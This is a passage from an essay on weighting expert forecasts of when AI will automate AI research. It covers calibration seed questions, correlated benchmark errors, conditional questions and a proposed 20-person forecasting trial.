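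A company might let a trusted third party score experts on confidential figures. METR lists internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey among the non-public evidence behind Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic shared some of this evidence with METR for other projects. The third party would have to publish only the experts' scores, because their individual answers, together with which bin the true figure fell into, could reveal the figure.

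Employees would skip questions about their own company, so experts would answer different numbers of questions, which affects their scores. Hanea and Nane describe a correction in which the analyst calculates each expert's shares from all their answers, then uses the same, smaller number of questions for *N* in the chi-square formula for every expert.

There is enough material for a first set of 15 to 30 seed questions, although many would depend on cooperation from METR or the companies. Questions that test research judgement are much scarcer than benchmarks.

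### The 2018 survey that tried calibration questions

AI researchers have answered calibration questions in a forecasting survey before. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses, 157 of which they counted as coming from experts. They mainly asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks people are paid to do.

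Each respondent also gave probabilities for four events that might happen within about three years. Two were about driverless cars, and one was about the quality of milestones reached by the AI company DeepMind. The fourth differed by conference. Respondents in Stockholm estimated the chance that OpenAI would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, and those in Prague estimated the chance that someone would use deepfakes to influence the American elections.

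Some of these events were still undecided when the researchers did their analysis. Rather than score the answers, they separated out the 41 of 157 experts who had given a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, reasoning that such certainty about the future is unjustified without inside information. These experts gave median dates similar to everyone else's, but the width of their ranges differed significantly from the others' for the two scenarios in which AI could do 99% of human tasks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

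The method can catch an extreme form of overconfidence, but it can't show whether someone who said 60% should have said 20%. Scoring the answers later would have helped only a little, because four yes-or-no questions are too few to measure anyone's calibration. They also differed in format from the target questions, which asked for the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. One question differed between Stockholm and Prague, so scores from the two groups wouldn't have been fully comparable. The Prague respondents, who were attending a conference on human-level AI, gave significantly earlier dates for the more demanding scenarios, and a good set of calibration questions could have provided some evidence about which group to believe.

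In 2020, Gruetzemacher and other researchers asked 15 specialists what people who forecast AI should study, for a research agenda also called *Forecasting AI Progress*. One of the highest priorities was finding ways to validate forecasts that are still partly unresolved.

### When one surprise counts ten times

The chi-square test in the classical model assumes that seed questions are independent, but errors in forecasts about AI tend to be correlated. Epoch AI looked at four measures of AI capability and found that progress on several of them sped up around the time reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared in 2024. Someone who failed to foresee these models could have made forecasts that were too low on many benchmarks because of that one mistake.

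Suppose Lena gives correct quantiles for ten benchmark scores. In nine years out of ten, progress is ordinary and no score exceeds its 95% quantile. In the remaining year there is a breakthrough, and each score has a 50% chance of exceeding its 95% quantile. Over many years, each score therefore exceeds that quantile 5% of the time (0.1 × 0.5), as it should.

If the questions were independent, five or more of the ten scores would exceed Lena's 95% quantiles in about one year in 16,000. If one breakthrough can raise many of the scores together, this would happen in about one year in 16. In such a year, Lena could easily get the same calibration score as Expert B, 0.00026, even though her quantiles are correct. Under the classical model, that score would count as overwhelming evidence against her, although it resulted from a single unlucky event.

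To see how much ten such questions are worth, let ρ be the correlation between any two of these misses. For estimating how often misses happen, *n* questions give about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In Lena's case ρ is about 0.47, so ten questions are worth 1.9 independent ones. Adding more benchmarks hardly helps, since a hundred would be worth only 2.1.

An analyst could allow for this by using the smaller number in the chi-square formula, as Hanea and Nane do when experts answered different numbers of questions. With two questions instead of ten, Expert B's statistical accuracy rises from 0.00026 to 0.28, and Expert A's from 0.83 to 0.98. A's score is then 3.5 times B's instead of more than 3,000 times. These scores reflect the evidence more fairly, but they do little to distinguish the experts. However, Hanea and Nane advise using the correction only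 to compare scores based on different numbers of questions, and nobody knows the true correlation between AI benchmarks.

It would be better to find seed questions that don't all depend on the speed of AI progress. Some could be about differences, such as which of two benchmarks will improve more, or how many months the best open models will trail the best closed ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has forecast the share of new staff at large technology companies who have at most a year's experience, and the capacity of the world's largest data centres. These depend partly on hiring policies and how fast companies can build, which makes the questions more independent of one another but less relevant to AI research.

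### Rewarding the people who bet on speed

A large panel makes shared surprises more harmful. If five of 50 experts always expect a breakthrough, the classical model could give those five nearly all the weight in a breakthrough year, but it would give them almost none in an ordinary year. Neither result would show that anyone knew when a breakthrough was coming.

A larger panel is also more likely to include someone who scores well by luck. If each expert has a 2% chance of getting an outstanding score by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 18% with ten experts and about 64% with 50. This is an argument against inviting the thousands of researchers who answered ESPAI and keeping the few with the best scores.

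Some of the seed questions should therefore be ones where fast progress would make the correct answer low. For example, experts could be asked what share of their time researchers spend writing code, which may fall if AI saves them a lot of time. An expert who gives high numbers for everything would do badly on such a question. The analyst can also test the experts' weights on questions from a later period, when progress might be slower than experts expected.

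### Milestones that never arrive

Questions about dates are difficult to score because the event may not happen before the analyst needs to score the answers. If Mateo's median for a benchmark result is June 2027 and no model has reached it by that December, the analyst knows that the true date is later than his median, but may not know whether it will be later than his 95% quantile. Leaving out unresolved questions would keep only the events that happened early, which would favour people who expect fast progress. The analyst can instead ask what the benchmark score will be on a fixed date, which always has an answer, and use date questions only when it is possible to score the experts' probabilities that the event will happen by certain dates.

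The milestone may never arrive, and seed questions about next year can't test whether it will. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, 15 of the 164 people who completed the questionnaire answered "never", or gave a wait of more than 5,000 years, for at least one scenario. All 15 gave such an answer for the scenarios in which AI can do 99% of human tasks, and five also gave one for AI that can do half of them.

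Seed questions from before automation also cannot show who understands what happens after it. If AI takes over most AI research, progress may speed up or run into a shortage of computing power, and someone who has been good at extending a steady trend may miss the change. Some of the measurements would also change meaning. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may stop reporting the time AI saves them on a task once they no longer think of the task as part of their job. The Forecasting Research Institute has so far found no clear relationship between people's short-run accuracy and their views on risk by 2100, so evidence is still needed that accuracy on seed questions predicts accuracy on questions about the distant future.

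### Linking near events to the milestone

Conditional questions can make this link explicit. The analyst asks for the probability of the milestone if some nearer event happens, and again if it doesn't. For an event with probability *q*, let *a* be the chance of the milestone if the event happens and *b* the chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is then

*P* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried such questions with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters in a pilot published in August 2025. They asked how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029, measured by "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

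| Median probability of threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Without any condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition reduced the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5. This suggests the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would soon succeed at such projects, and much less about what would follow if it did. Neither group would have learned much from AI outperforming people on RE-Bench's day-long problems, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

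The results are only suggestive because there were so few participants that one or two could move a median, and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR also saw signs that participants interpreted the definition of acceleration differently. Resolving the question would require an expert panel to judge how much more capable one model was than another.

A conditional question is informative if the answer is uncertain and would change people's minds. One way to measure this is by how much learning the answer should reduce the expected Brier penalty for the milestone, which is

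*q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*)².

Suppose a superforecaster gives *P* = 8% and *a* = 18%, and thinks AI has a 30% chance of succeeding at the month-long projects. Then *b* must be about 3.7%. Learning whether it succeeds would reduce the expected penalty from 0.074 to 0.069, or by about 6%, so a question closely related to a milestone can still leave most of the uncertainty.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for informative questions more systematically in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their views. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten popular ones from forecasting platforms, and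 nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025).

The most informative question scored only 6.3% of the maximum possible value on the study's measure, compared with 0.3% for the best question from the platforms. The study concerned extinction, not the automation of research, and its eight forecasters had to make quick judgements about very unlikely events. But the procedure would be easy to apply to automated AI research. An analyst could ask AI researchers what they would need to see by the end of next year to move their forecast date for an automated AI researcher by five years.

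These conditional probabilities are untested opinions. When the nearer event resolves, the analyst can score people's forecasts of it and check whether they change their minds as much as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues recommend such a check when their questions begin to resolve in 2030. It would show whether people had been consistent, but the accuracy of their conditional forecasts would remain unknown until it was clear whether the milestone had been reached.

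### An illustrative trial

The following design illustrates how a trial could deal with these problems. It would have 20 panelists, about the most that Bamber and colleagues think useful. Ten would be AI researchers, including people from at least three leading companies, five would be outside evaluators of AI systems, and five would be superforecasters. The organisers would choose the panelists by published criteria, without looking at their past forecasts of AI progress.

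Panelists would give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for 30 seed questions, with six from each of five families:

| Family | Unpublished present facts | Resolved within 6 months | Resolved in months 7 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable tasks, such as time horizons | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tasks that need judgement, such as designing evaluations | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Effects on people's work, such as trial results and time use | 3 | 1 | 2 |
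| Inputs, such as compute efficiency and data-centre capacity | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Differences, such as which of two benchmarks improves more | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A question about differences would ask for a number, such as the gap in percentage points, because the classical model can't combine quantiles with yes-or-no answers. The first 20 questions would set the weights and the last ten would test them. Splitting the questions by time is stricter than splitting them at random, because a random split could put questions affected by the same breakthrough in both sets.

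Panelists would forecast when AI will be able to do the whole occupation of AI researcher, using ESPAI's definition. Each would answer the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions of the question on different days, with half starting with each. They would then see both curves, explain any difference and revise their answers if they wished. In separate questions, they would estimate the chance that the milestone never arrives, and the chance that it arrives by 2030 under two conditions: that AI succeeds at month-long research projects by the end of the following year, and that it doesn't.

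The trial could also help to show which version is more accurate, which Grace and colleagues don't know. Panelists would forecast ten further events that might happen within a year, such as a public model reaching a certain score. Each panelist would give quantiles for the dates of five randomly assigned events, and the probabilities that each of the other five happens within six and twelve months. The analyst would read the same two probabilities off the quantile answers and compare the two versions' Brier scores.

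Before seeing any results, the analyst would publish the rules for three competing forecasts. The first would use performance weights with a lenient cutoff of 0.01, calculated with a reduced number of questions to allow for dependence. The second would average all 20 panelists' distributions equally. The third would extend past trends wherever data exist, with ranges based on the past errors of similar extrapolations. A simple trend can be hard to outperform. *Forecasting AI Progress* notes that the first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook extrapolated from the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that one would overtake the best human player in 1997.

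The analyst would use performance weights for the main forecast only if they beat equal weights on the ten held-out questions, and still did so with any one family removed. Otherwise the analyst would use equal weights, and would publish both forecasts in either case. If the trend did better than both panels on the questions it covered, the panel's judgement would have added nothing there, and its date for the milestone would deserve less trust. Ten questions are too few for a firm conclusion, so the organisers would repeat the trial each year with the same people and new questions to see whether the best forecasters in one year were still among the best in the next.
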